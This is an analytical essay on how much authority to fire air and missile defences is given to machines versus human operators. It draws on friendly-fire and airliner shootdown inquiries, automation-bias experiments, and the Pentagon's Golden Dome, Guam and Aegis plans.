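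Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but chose to wait. This gave the crew about another minute and a half, but the information reaching him got worse during that time.

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 nautical miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of its course and because it gave off no fighter radar signals. Some of his crew used its transponder code and altitude to identify it as a civilian flight. The comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it, but it does show that people could read the evidence correctly in the time available.

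It is unclear whether a more automatic ship would have held its fire. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have engaged if he had relied only on the computers. But Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and a crew member had already labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Whether an automatic mode would have fired depends on how the firing rules treated that label, and the navy left those rules out of the public report. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought correct altitude reports would probably not have changed the captain's mind. The aircraft was still approaching and had not answered the ship's warnings.

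The ship's computer system may have caused part of the confusion. The airliner's track number was first 4474, but the system then changed it to 4131. Fogarty's timeline shows that a console operator later called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, about 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. After the shootdown, the ship reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 383. Some later analysts think someone read out the wrong aircraft's data. Fogarty examined a related fault in the data link and ruled it out. He attributed the false reports mainly to stress and misreading.

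Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its corridor. Investigators could correct this only because the ship had recorded its own data.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

In the Vincennes case the machine had better information than the crew, whereas in Iraq in 2003 the Patriot system misidentified targets and its crews accepted the identification.

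On the night of 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado descending towards its base. The battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. This was level 1 again, since the crew chose to launch.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which traced the aircraft's labelling as an anti-radiation missile to the computer's rules. Programmers had based the rules on many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The board thought the rules should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

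Several other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's encrypted identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

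The army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. A delay would have helped here, because the Tornado's path was changing and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The board listed the crew's training and firing doctrine among the causes. American investigators put more weight on the aircraft's transponder. They found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings can be true, because the procedures themselves may have been flawed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

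Eleven days later, Patriot interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their agreement was weak confirmation because they were all relying on the same kind of system.

According to Scharre's *Army of None*, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado incident. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. In that account, nobody had time to object once the launchers were ready, so the system was at level 4 in practice, although the officers believed they still controlled the shot.

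MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar. By then, pilots had reason to fear their own side's Patriot batteries.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It counted about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights. That gave batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

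Suppose the computer recognises every real missile but mislabels one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about 41 false alarms. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, so more than four fifths of the objects labelled as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. In a raid of 200 missiles with 50 friendly aircraft nearby, the same computer would raise 0.05 false alarms on average, and almost every label would be right. How far a crew should trust a missile label therefore depends on the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft as well as on the computer's accuracy.

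### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting an American response. The unit was using a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system on a vehicle, and here too a human operator decided to fire.

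Iran's civil aviation investigators found in their 2021 final report that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north afterwards. The error of more than 100 degrees made an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport look like something flying towards the city. The operator tried to report the contact to a command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without permission about a minute after detecting the aircraft, and then fired a second missile. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

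The investigators said that the operator should not have fired without a reply. So the rules required a second person's approval, but the equipment did not enforce this, and the operator broke the rules when the radio link failed. A system that could not launch without a code from the command centre would not have fired on the airliner, but it would be useless in a real attack if an enemy jammed the link.

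Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account deserves more suspicion than the others. A Canadian government team found no evidence that senior officials had planned the attack, but blamed them for keeping the airspace open and for the poor state of their air defences. In 2021 an Ontario judge found that the shootdown had been intentional, in a lawsuit that Iran did not contest. The misaligned radar would explain why the operator took the aircraft for a threat, but not why airliners were still taking off over air defence units on high alert.

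### USS Gettysburg

The Vincennes had been one of the first Aegis ships in combat. More than 36 years later, after decades of improvements to software and training, another Aegis cruiser fired at friendly aircraft.

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea as two F/A-18 Super Hornets returned to the carrier from a night of strikes on the Houthis. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and launched an SM-2 at each, about a minute apart. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

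The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones that night, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, so this was not a saturation attack. Investigators attributed the shots to the captain's decision to engage, so a person had approved them. The public accounts of their redacted report do not include how many seconds he had to decide.

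The ship's systems had labelled the jets "unknown" instead of friendly. Its identification equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

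The sailors on watch didn't know that the identification system was not working, and this mattered more than the fault itself. A crew that believes the system is working will read "unknown" as a sign that an aircraft is hostile, while a crew that knows friendly aircraft may not show up as friendly can learn little from that label. The sailors also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

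Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. An SM-2 reaches its target much sooner than that, so a supervisor at level 3 would have to recognise a mistake much faster than this crew did.

Navy investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they found his decision wrong given all the information available to the crew, and also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The navy removed him from command in January 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also cites a lack of joint training and of sailors willing to challenge a decision. The cruiser had spent only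 seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier's group.

Problems beyond the captain's judgement also contributed. Navy officials told TWZ that the fault in how Aegis handled identification signals affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the group's equipment and training problems.

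### The F-15s over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the second day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Central Command gave no cause for the mistake because an investigation was still under way.

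According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three jets, and the damage to one of them fits that account. Many people had assumed that a ground battery was responsible. The pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones (AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-tech raid with two F-5 jets had caused the confusion, though they have an obvious reason to take credit (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*).

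If the reports are right, a fighter pilot made the mistake, and the incident has little to do with automatic ground defences. Without a published inquiry, it can't be classified with the other cases.

### Sorting the errors

| Case | Who or what fired | Time to decide | What the equipment showed | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain approved (level 1) | About 3 min 40 s, with less than a minute at the end | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Human misreading |
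| Tornado, 2003 | Crew approved (level 1) | About 1 min | An anti-radiation missile | Machine misclassification, over-trust, failed identification of friends |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, in Scharre's account (level 4) | None once the launchers were ready | A ballistic missile | Machine misclassification, over-trust |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator, without permission | 10 s by a general's account, about 1 min by the investigators' | An aircraft heading for Tehran | Misaligned radar, human misreading |
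| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain approved | Not public | Aircraft marked "unknown" | Failed identification of friends, over-trust, human misreading |

Most of these cases involve more than one kind of error, and usually the person who was supposed to catch one of the errors missed it. A person approved or chose the shot in four of the five cases, and people decided to fire on both airliners, which account for 466 of the 469 deaths. Anyone who defends human approval as a safeguard has to explain these cases.

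These incidents don't show that machines are safer. Navies and armies have mostly kept people in charge of firing near aircraft, so people have had more opportunities to make this mistake. A fair comparison would need the number of times that operators and automatic modes correctly held their fire, but nobody investigates those cases.

The remedy also depends on the error. A computer with the right data and a simple rule, such as never firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, might have saved Iran Air 655, though an attacker could learn to imitate an airliner. It would not have helped the Tornado, because the computer itself misclassified the aircraft. If friendly aircraft can't identify themselves, neither a person nor a machine can reliably tell them from enemies, and the useful fix is to repair the transponder or the data link.

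Waiting also helps more in some cases than in others. It would probably have saved the Tornado and prevented the second half of the Gettysburg's engagement, because better information was on its way. It was less likely to help on the Vincennes, where the better information was already on the console and nobody looked at it.

### What Hawley found in the Patriot crews

After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army asked its engineering psychologist John Hawley to find out what had gone wrong with the crews. A general at the air defence school worried about the crews' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent several years interviewing soldiers, reviewing the incidents and watching crews train.

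They traced the problem to two decisions the army had made long before the war. It had automated Patriot's functions one after another without working out what was left for the operators to do, and it had trained crews in drills with set responses to familiar situations. A crew trained that way learns to carry out an engagement quickly but gets little practice in noticing when the computer's assessment is wrong, which was the one thing people were still needed for in automatic mode.

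Hawley also doubts that anyone can watch a reliable machine for hours and then take over in seconds. Better training helps, but in his experience it takes much longer than the army was willing to allow, and units tend to gradually return to drills. This research explains the accidents well, but it was not a controlled experiment, so we can't know from it how many mistakes a better-trained crew would have made.

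In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (November 2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared the army's handling of Patriot with the navy's handling of Aegis. They credited the navy with keeping its crews more closely involved, a lesson it had drawn from the Vincennes. The paper came out a month before the Gettysburg fired on the two jets.

### Experiments on trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. It can lead a person to miss something the machine did not flag, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students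 without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

The second result resembles what happened in the Tornado case, although the participants were students at a simple simulator rather than a missile crew. It occurred without fear or fatigue, which suggests that people can defer to a machine even without combat stress.

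Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether familiarity with AI affects automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

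People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on a new system could make them worse at supervising it. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was hard or the adviser sounded competent. Both conditions are common in missile defence, because the targets are ambiguous and manufacturers usually tell crews that their systems work.

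The study was large enough to make the pattern fairly convincing as a description of the general public. But its participants were not operators, and they judged aircraft one at a time with nothing at stake. Operators might know less about AI than some of the participants but far more about aircraft.

The kind of help a machine gives its operator also matters. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, asked 18 people to match weapons to enemy targets. In some trials the computer only organised the information, and in others it recommended a decision. Reliable automation made people faster in both cases. When a generally reliable system made a mistake, people's accuracy fell further if it had been recommending decisions. When the system was often wrong, both kinds of help did harm.

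The sample was small, at eighteen people, but the result is directly relevant to the choice between automating calculation and automating permission. A person who sees organised evidence can still notice that it doesn't add up, while a recommendation encourages them to agree. Level 1 therefore covers quite different safeguards, depending on whether the officer sees the aircraft's height, speed and route or only a box marked "missile" and a button.

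### Experiments on better displays

The Vincennes disaster led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) in 1990. Its psychologists studied how officers make decisions in a ship's combat centre and found that they seldom compare several options. Mostly, officers recognise a situation as a familiar type and act accordingly, and when the evidence is confusing they build a story that explains it. This can be fast and accurate, but it also helps to explain how the crew of the Vincennes could decide the aircraft was an F-14 and then take everything else they heard as confirmation.

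The researchers designed a display to counter this. It showed how a track's height and speed had changed over time, which would have made the airliner's climb obvious. It also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, without choosing one.

In one evaluation, eight pairs of experienced officers, each pair acting as captain and tactical action officer, worked through crowded coastal scenarios with and without the display. With it, they asked fewer clarifying questions and were more likely to take defensive action against real threats in time, so helping them check the evidence did not slow them down. The scenarios were realistic, but eight pairs were too few to measure how often a crew would make a rare and fatal mistake.

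Some of the same researchers later tested a simpler idea, an algorithm that dimmed the symbols of aircraft that seemed less threatening (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005, *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*). Twenty-seven experienced navy users monitored a crowded simulated airspace and responded to threatening aircraft 25 per cent faster with the dimming than without it. The dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they considered threatening, and they kept checking the dimmed ones.

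That is a considerable gain in speed without handing over any authority to fire. If the same improvement cut each approval from 10 seconds to 7.5, the ship's officer in the earlier example could approve shots at nine of the 20 slow sea-skimming missiles in time instead of seven, which would still leave 11.

### The Air Force's 2025 trials

More recent trials have focused on planning. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, worked on simulated problems with and without AI software from several companies. The software proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target, and people judged the proposals.

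In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude told reporters about a trial in which software produced about ten plans in roughly ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force later reported that 97 per cent of plans from the best software were viable, against 48 per cent of those from human teams, which had taken about 19 minutes.

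Those results are strong evidence for letting software draw up the plan, as the weapon-assignment research also suggests. They don't bear much on identification. A plan counts as viable if the chosen forces could carry it out, but carrying it out would still be a disaster if the "incoming missile" were actually a Super Hornet. The trials also don't show how carefully people would check the plans in combat. If the software is right 97 per cent of the time, its operators will see few mistakes and may stop looking for them.

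### A raid of hundreds

The inquiries and the experiments both show that people tend to accept a label from a system that is usually right, and that they check it more often when they can see the evidence behind it. They also show that a crew that doesn't know what its equipment is missing will misread what it does show. The experiments support the navy's decision after 1988 to seek better displays as well as more training.

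Neither kind of evidence covers the situation planners invoke most often, a person supervising the defence against hundreds of missiles. The Vincennes fired at one aircraft, and the Gettysburg's group faced four real targets. The TADMUS scenarios were crowded, but the officers still considered individual aircraft, and the DASH teams worked on planning problems. With 300 doubtful tracks instead of one, the supervisor would probably have to judge the raid as a whole. Nobody has shown how well people can spot two friendly aircraft among that many tracks, or how quickly they could stop the system from firing at them.

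Researchers could test this in a simulator by hiding a few friendly aircraft in large raids, disabling some of their transponders and counting how many the crew saves at each level of delegation. They would need many trials, because a crew that sees 100 friendly aircraft and shoots at none could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Over the 41,000 flights of the 2003 war, that rate would mean shooting at more than 1,200 friendly aircraft. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the crew would have to see about 3,000 friendly aircraft without shooting at any.

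## What planners propose for Golden Dome, Guam and the fleet

American planners also expect raids of hundreds of missiles. In August 2025 the Pentagon briefed defence companies on Golden Dome. One attendee said the system would need AI because it might face hundreds of Russian or Chinese missiles, rather than a dozen or so from North Korea or Iran, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). The Pentagon's slides mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would mean in practice.

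Since then, officials have said a lot about how computers would track missiles and match them with interceptors, but much less about who or what would give permission to fire.

### What the Pentagon plans to build

President Trump ordered Golden Dome on 27 January 2025. The order described missiles and other aerial attacks as "the most catastrophic threat" to the country, according to Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force. Trump wanted a defence against Russia and China as well as weaker states.

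The United States defends its homeland with a single layer of ground-based interceptors, built to stop a small North Korean attack. In April 2026 Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told senators that the country had no defence at home against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

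Golden Dome would add layers of defence. Interceptors in orbit would attack missiles during the boost phase, or later as they coast through space or glide. Ground-based interceptors would engage any that got through, followed by batteries such as THAAD and Patriot. The 2025 slides also showed 11 short-range batteries around the country. General Guetlein told the senators that the plan included lasers and ways of stopping missiles before launch, but he would not discuss the number or type of interceptors in public.

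The command-and-control software is the part of Golden Dome that matters most for delegation. Guetlein put it first among his priorities in July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026) quotes him calling it a "glue layer" on top of the systems that already control each type of weapon. It would combine data from all the sensors and pick an interceptor for each missile. By April 2026, 11 companies were working on it together.

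Guetlein expects the programme to cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion covers 20 years and is for a different system, one that would carry out all of Trump's order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the programme's design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

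Twelve companies have contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype interceptors for use in orbit. The companies have to pass four tests, which the Space Force calls gates. All 12 passed the first, which covered designs and components. Flight tests for the second begin in 2027. At the third gate an interceptor has to work in space, and at the fourth it has to work with the rest of Golden Dome. The Pentagon will decide whether to buy any only after the fourth gate, and Guetlein told Defense Daily that the decision will depend on whether it can afford them in large numbers.

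The programme may run out of money before then. Most of its funding came from a single bill in July 2025, and the Senate majority leader indicated in September 2026 that a second such bill was unlikely. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with money the Pentagon had already committed. Guetlein says that if Congress provides no more, the programme will stop with whatever it has delivered. That could include software that links existing batteries, and someone would still have to decide how much authority to give that software.

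### An attack on the people who give permission

On 17 September 2026 Guetlein announced that Golden Dome would arrive in two stages. The first, due by 2028, would mostly link existing weapons. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* describes this stage's purpose as deterring a limited attack by a rogue nation or a strike aimed at killing American leaders, which planners call decapitation. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology.

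The two attacks leave the defence very different amounts of time to respond. A long-range missile from North Korea takes about 40 minutes to arrive. If North Korea fired ten, an officer who spent 10 seconds on each could approve shots at all of them in less than two minutes. The defence could therefore stay at level 1, where a person approves each shot, as long as it attacked the missiles after the boost phase.

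A strike on Washington could come from much closer. A ballistic missile launched from a submarine 1,000 kilometres away would arrive in about eight minutes. A subsonic cruise missile would take more than an hour from the same distance. But if it flew 50 metres above the surface, a radar on a 20-metre mast would not detect it until it was about 48 kilometres away, which at 0.25 kilometres per second leaves roughly three minutes to respond. That is enough time for a trained officer, but probably only if the officer already holds engagement authority and does not have to reach the President first.

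The President may also be the target. Authority over the existing ground-based interceptors originates with the President, and if every shot needed a decision from the White House, the first missile to get through could disable the defence against the missiles behind it. A government that fears such a strike therefore has to give someone else authority before the attack.

The President could give that authority to several commanders in different places and set an order in which they take over from each other. President Eisenhower did something similar in the 1950s, when he gave air defence commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft if they had no time to ask him. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, has now created Joint Task Force Gold to operate Golden Dome's defences, according to a Pentagon news release. Its duty officers are an obvious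 choice to hold the authority. They could approve shots singly or in groups, so no machine would have to be authorised to fire by itself.

The harder case is a battery that loses contact with everyone. Guetlein told the senators that, where possible, parts of the system would be able to operate while disconnected. To fire in that state, a battery needs either officers who already have authority or, if it has no crew, preset firing rules. Guetlein did not tell the senators which he intends. During the roughly hour-long hearing, they asked him about money, deterrence, cyberattacks and staffing, but not about who would authorise a launch.

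### Guetlein's dial

Guetlein proposes an adjustable level of delegation. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that he said on 14 September 2026 that control of Golden Dome could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. He had similarly described to the August symposium a choice of settings that ran up to full automation.

The peacetime setting could be level 1 or 2, and the top setting level 3 or 4. A single dial also combines functions that engineers can automate separately. The computer could track missiles and assign interceptors automatically at every setting, while a person kept the power to classify targets and give permission. Guetlein has not said which of these functions would change as the dial moves.

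An adjustable dial for automation suits a war that builds up over days. A commander could raise the level of automation when missiles started to arrive and lower it when they stopped, as an Aegis captain does with firing doctrine. The dial would work badly against a surprise strike on a country's leaders, because the attack would come in peacetime, when the dial was set for the most human control. Someone would have to recognise the attack and change the setting within minutes, and that person might be among the first killed.

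Engineers could avoid this by letting the system raise its own level of automation when it detects a launch. But a system that can authorize itself to fire effectively has that authority already, because the peacetime setting of level 1 would last only until the system detected a launch.

Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would then handle on its own, and which it would reject. They also ask what it would do with a track that might be a missile or debris. They searched the contracts awarded so far and found money for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon or for a way to rehearse and test them. They propose a separate decision layer, built to open standards and assembled by a company that doesn't sell the weapons. They work in the industry that would get this work, which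 is a reason to be more cautious about their proposal than about their questions.

They also accept Guetlein's premise that no chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time available, although at level 2 a commander could still approve the response to a whole raid.

Giving people more time to decide whether to fire requires more interceptors in orbit, which raises the cost. By the American Physical Society's figures, a 30-second pause for that decision can more than double the number needed. If the Pentagon buys the smaller number to save money, it can't later add the pause without leaving gaps in the defence. The budget could therefore determine how much of the decision is delegated to machines, even though the people setting it would be thinking mainly about cost.

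Interceptors that attack missiles as they coast through space would leave more time for approval than those that attack during boost. In December 2025 the Space Force asked companies for prototypes of these midcourse interceptors, after awarding contracts for boost-phase versions, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). A constellation that worked only in midcourse would give a person minutes to approve its shots, but it would have to tell warheads from decoys, which is difficult.

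In January 2026 Guetlein said he had kept quiet about the programme to protect the system from adversaries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. By then he had briefed more than 350 companies. Secrecy makes sense for the evidence that would change the system's level of automation, since an enemy could use it to trick the system. It is harder to justify for who holds authority, which the American military already publishes for the ground-based interceptors.

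### Calls for full automation

The clearest call for machine authority comes from outside the government. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, demanded battle management without human input, Sherman reported in August 2025. That would put Golden Dome at level 4, or level 3 if a person could still halt it. Her argument is strong for the boost phase, where 30 seconds matter a great deal, but much weaker for a warhead that coasts through space for 20 minutes. A single rule for the whole system would apply to both cases.

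Patrick Biltgen, a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, took a more conditional position the same month. According to SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), he called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said some situations might need a "full auto mode", provided engineers had properly verified and validated it. The system would operate at level 3 or 4 only in those situations.

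Biltgen also complained that nobody had defined Golden Dome's requirements, including whether it should protect only the homeland or also stop hypersonic weapons over the ocean. That weakens his condition, because engineers validate a system by checking that it does what its users need, and they can't do this for automatic fire until someone decides what it should fire at and where.

His colleague Dan Wald described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which sounds like level 3. But Wald also said that the software would recommend intercepts, so a person might still approve them, at level 1 or 2. Defense One took him to mean that people could still oversee firing. Both men work for Booz Allen, which has a stake in the programme as one of the 12 companies developing interceptors for use in orbit.

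Wald also said that automation could cut the number of people needed from a dozen to "two men in a can". Holmes similarly said in February 2026 that more autonomy would reduce staffing and therefore costs. She described AI as a way to present options to decision-makers, which implies level 1 or 2.

Cutting staff can undermine that arrangement. If each person could approve a shot every 10 seconds, 12 people could approve 72 a minute, while two people could approve only 12. In practice, not everyone in a crew of 12 would have authority to fire, but the smaller crew would still reach its limit sooner. Staffing cuts made to save money may therefore be part of the reason that the remaining operators can't keep up with a raid and automatic fire is the only setting fast enough.

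Officials also say that Golden Dome should give people more time. At a Reagan Foundation forum in December 2025, a panellist told Guetlein that their job was to give the President more time and more options. Guetlein (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, promised to "expand decision space" if deterrence failed. This is compatible with automatic interception if the extra time is for deciding how to retaliate. A machine could shoot down the first missiles within seconds, and the President could then spend longer finding out who had fired them. But that time would come too late for anyone to check whether the interceptors should fire.

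### What the first tests showed

The programme held its first two large tests in autumn 2025 and June 2026. Guetlein has said little about the first test except that it hit its target and supported his approach to command and control. The second was at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many incoming targets, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026).

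Taken literally, this means the machine fired without approval, at level 3 or 4. But Hegseth may have meant that it carried out every step after a person gave permission. An Aegis crew can also use an automatic setting this way, as the Dahlgren demonstration showed.

The targets were drones and cruise missiles. Many weapons of both kinds are slow enough for a person to approve each shot, unless a large number arrive together. They are also the weapons a defence is most likely to confuse with ordinary aircraft. The military controls the airspace over White Sands, so a safe test there may not show whether the system would recognise an airliner.

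Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's vice director, said the two tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes him saying that the programme wants "to learn where failure is". Hegseth called the June test flawless, and Guetlein said it met every objective. If so, the test provided useful evidence that the parts work together but revealed little about where they fail. The test planned for 2027 should reveal more, since Guetlein wants it to be more complex.

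### Guam as a place to study operators

The Army is using the defence of Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, to prepare for Golden Dome. It expects the Guam Defense System to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and to cost about $3.5 billion in total. The system connects 25 Army, Navy, Air Force and Missile Defense Agency projects through a common battle manager, which lets separate weapons work together. Soldiers are already on the island, learning to operate the equipment and writing procedures for it.

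In March 2025 Major General Lozano told Defense News that after the main Guam tests in 2026, the Army would use what it had learned there to start testing AI and remote control for Golden Dome. It would then use Lozano's list of operators' tasks, described earlier, to identify which ones software could take over.

Many of those tasks don't involve permission. One of Lozano's examples was checking that a system's clock agrees with satellite time, which a computer can do more reliably than a tired soldier without taking authority from anyone. Identifying an aircraft is different, because the person at the console may be the only one who notices that the computer's answer makes no sense. Lozano has not published a list of the decisions the software would hand back to people.

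He also wants launchers that don't need crews beside them. A launcher now typically has a crew of two or three. At home, the Army might put missiles in containers or in the ground, control them remotely and check on them every couple of weeks. That would remove one of the limits Scharre found in older automatic defences, which was that operators could reach the weapon and disable it by hand. A remote operator would depend on a link that an enemy could cut, as with interceptors in orbit.

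Guam is also an imperfect model for defending a continent. Guetlein told the senators that Guam needs a point defence, like the protection around a single jewel in a museum, whereas the homeland needs something closer to security for the whole museum. Guam's operators can learn the normal air traffic around one island, including flights into its civilian airport. Operators of a national network would be responsible for many such places at once. The Army can therefore use Guam to learn which routine tasks to automate, but it should be more careful about applying error rates measured there to the mainland.

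Some of these soldiers may soon have a domestic mission. In October 2026 an Army official confirmed that the service had earmarked an air defence unit to support Golden Dome, according to *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (Seck, 2026). American forces abroad may also later use Golden Dome's command-and-control system, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. If they do, they could end up using a firing rule written for a nuclear attack on the United States in a theatre full of allied aircraft, much as Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard.

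### Aegis against hypersonic missiles

The Navy plans to counter hypersonic missiles mainly with better interceptors, sensors and software. Its SM-6 interceptor can attack some of them in their final dive. The Missile Defense Agency and Japan are developing the Glide Phase Interceptor, which Aegis ships would launch in the 2030s to hit gliders earlier in flight. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, told senators that in the past two years it had sent hundreds of updates to Aegis, THAAD and the network that links them. During the war with Iran, operators sometimes changed their tactics within a day of seeing the enemy do something new.

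None of this requires a new kind of authority, because a captain could already write a rule that put very fast missiles under Auto-Special, the setting in which the ship fires unless someone stops it. Such a rule might be safer than one for slower missiles. No airliner or friendly fighter flies at more than 1.5 kilometres per second, so the rule would exclude aircraft like those that the Vincennes and the Gettysburg fired on.

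This is one of the better arguments for automatic fire against hypersonic weapons, and it rests more on identification than on a shortage of time. But it depends on the track being correct. In 2003 Patriot operators thought they saw a ballistic missile when Lieutenant White's jet was approaching, so a sensor can report a speed for an object that doesn't exist. A careful rule would require two independent sensors to agree before the ship fired.

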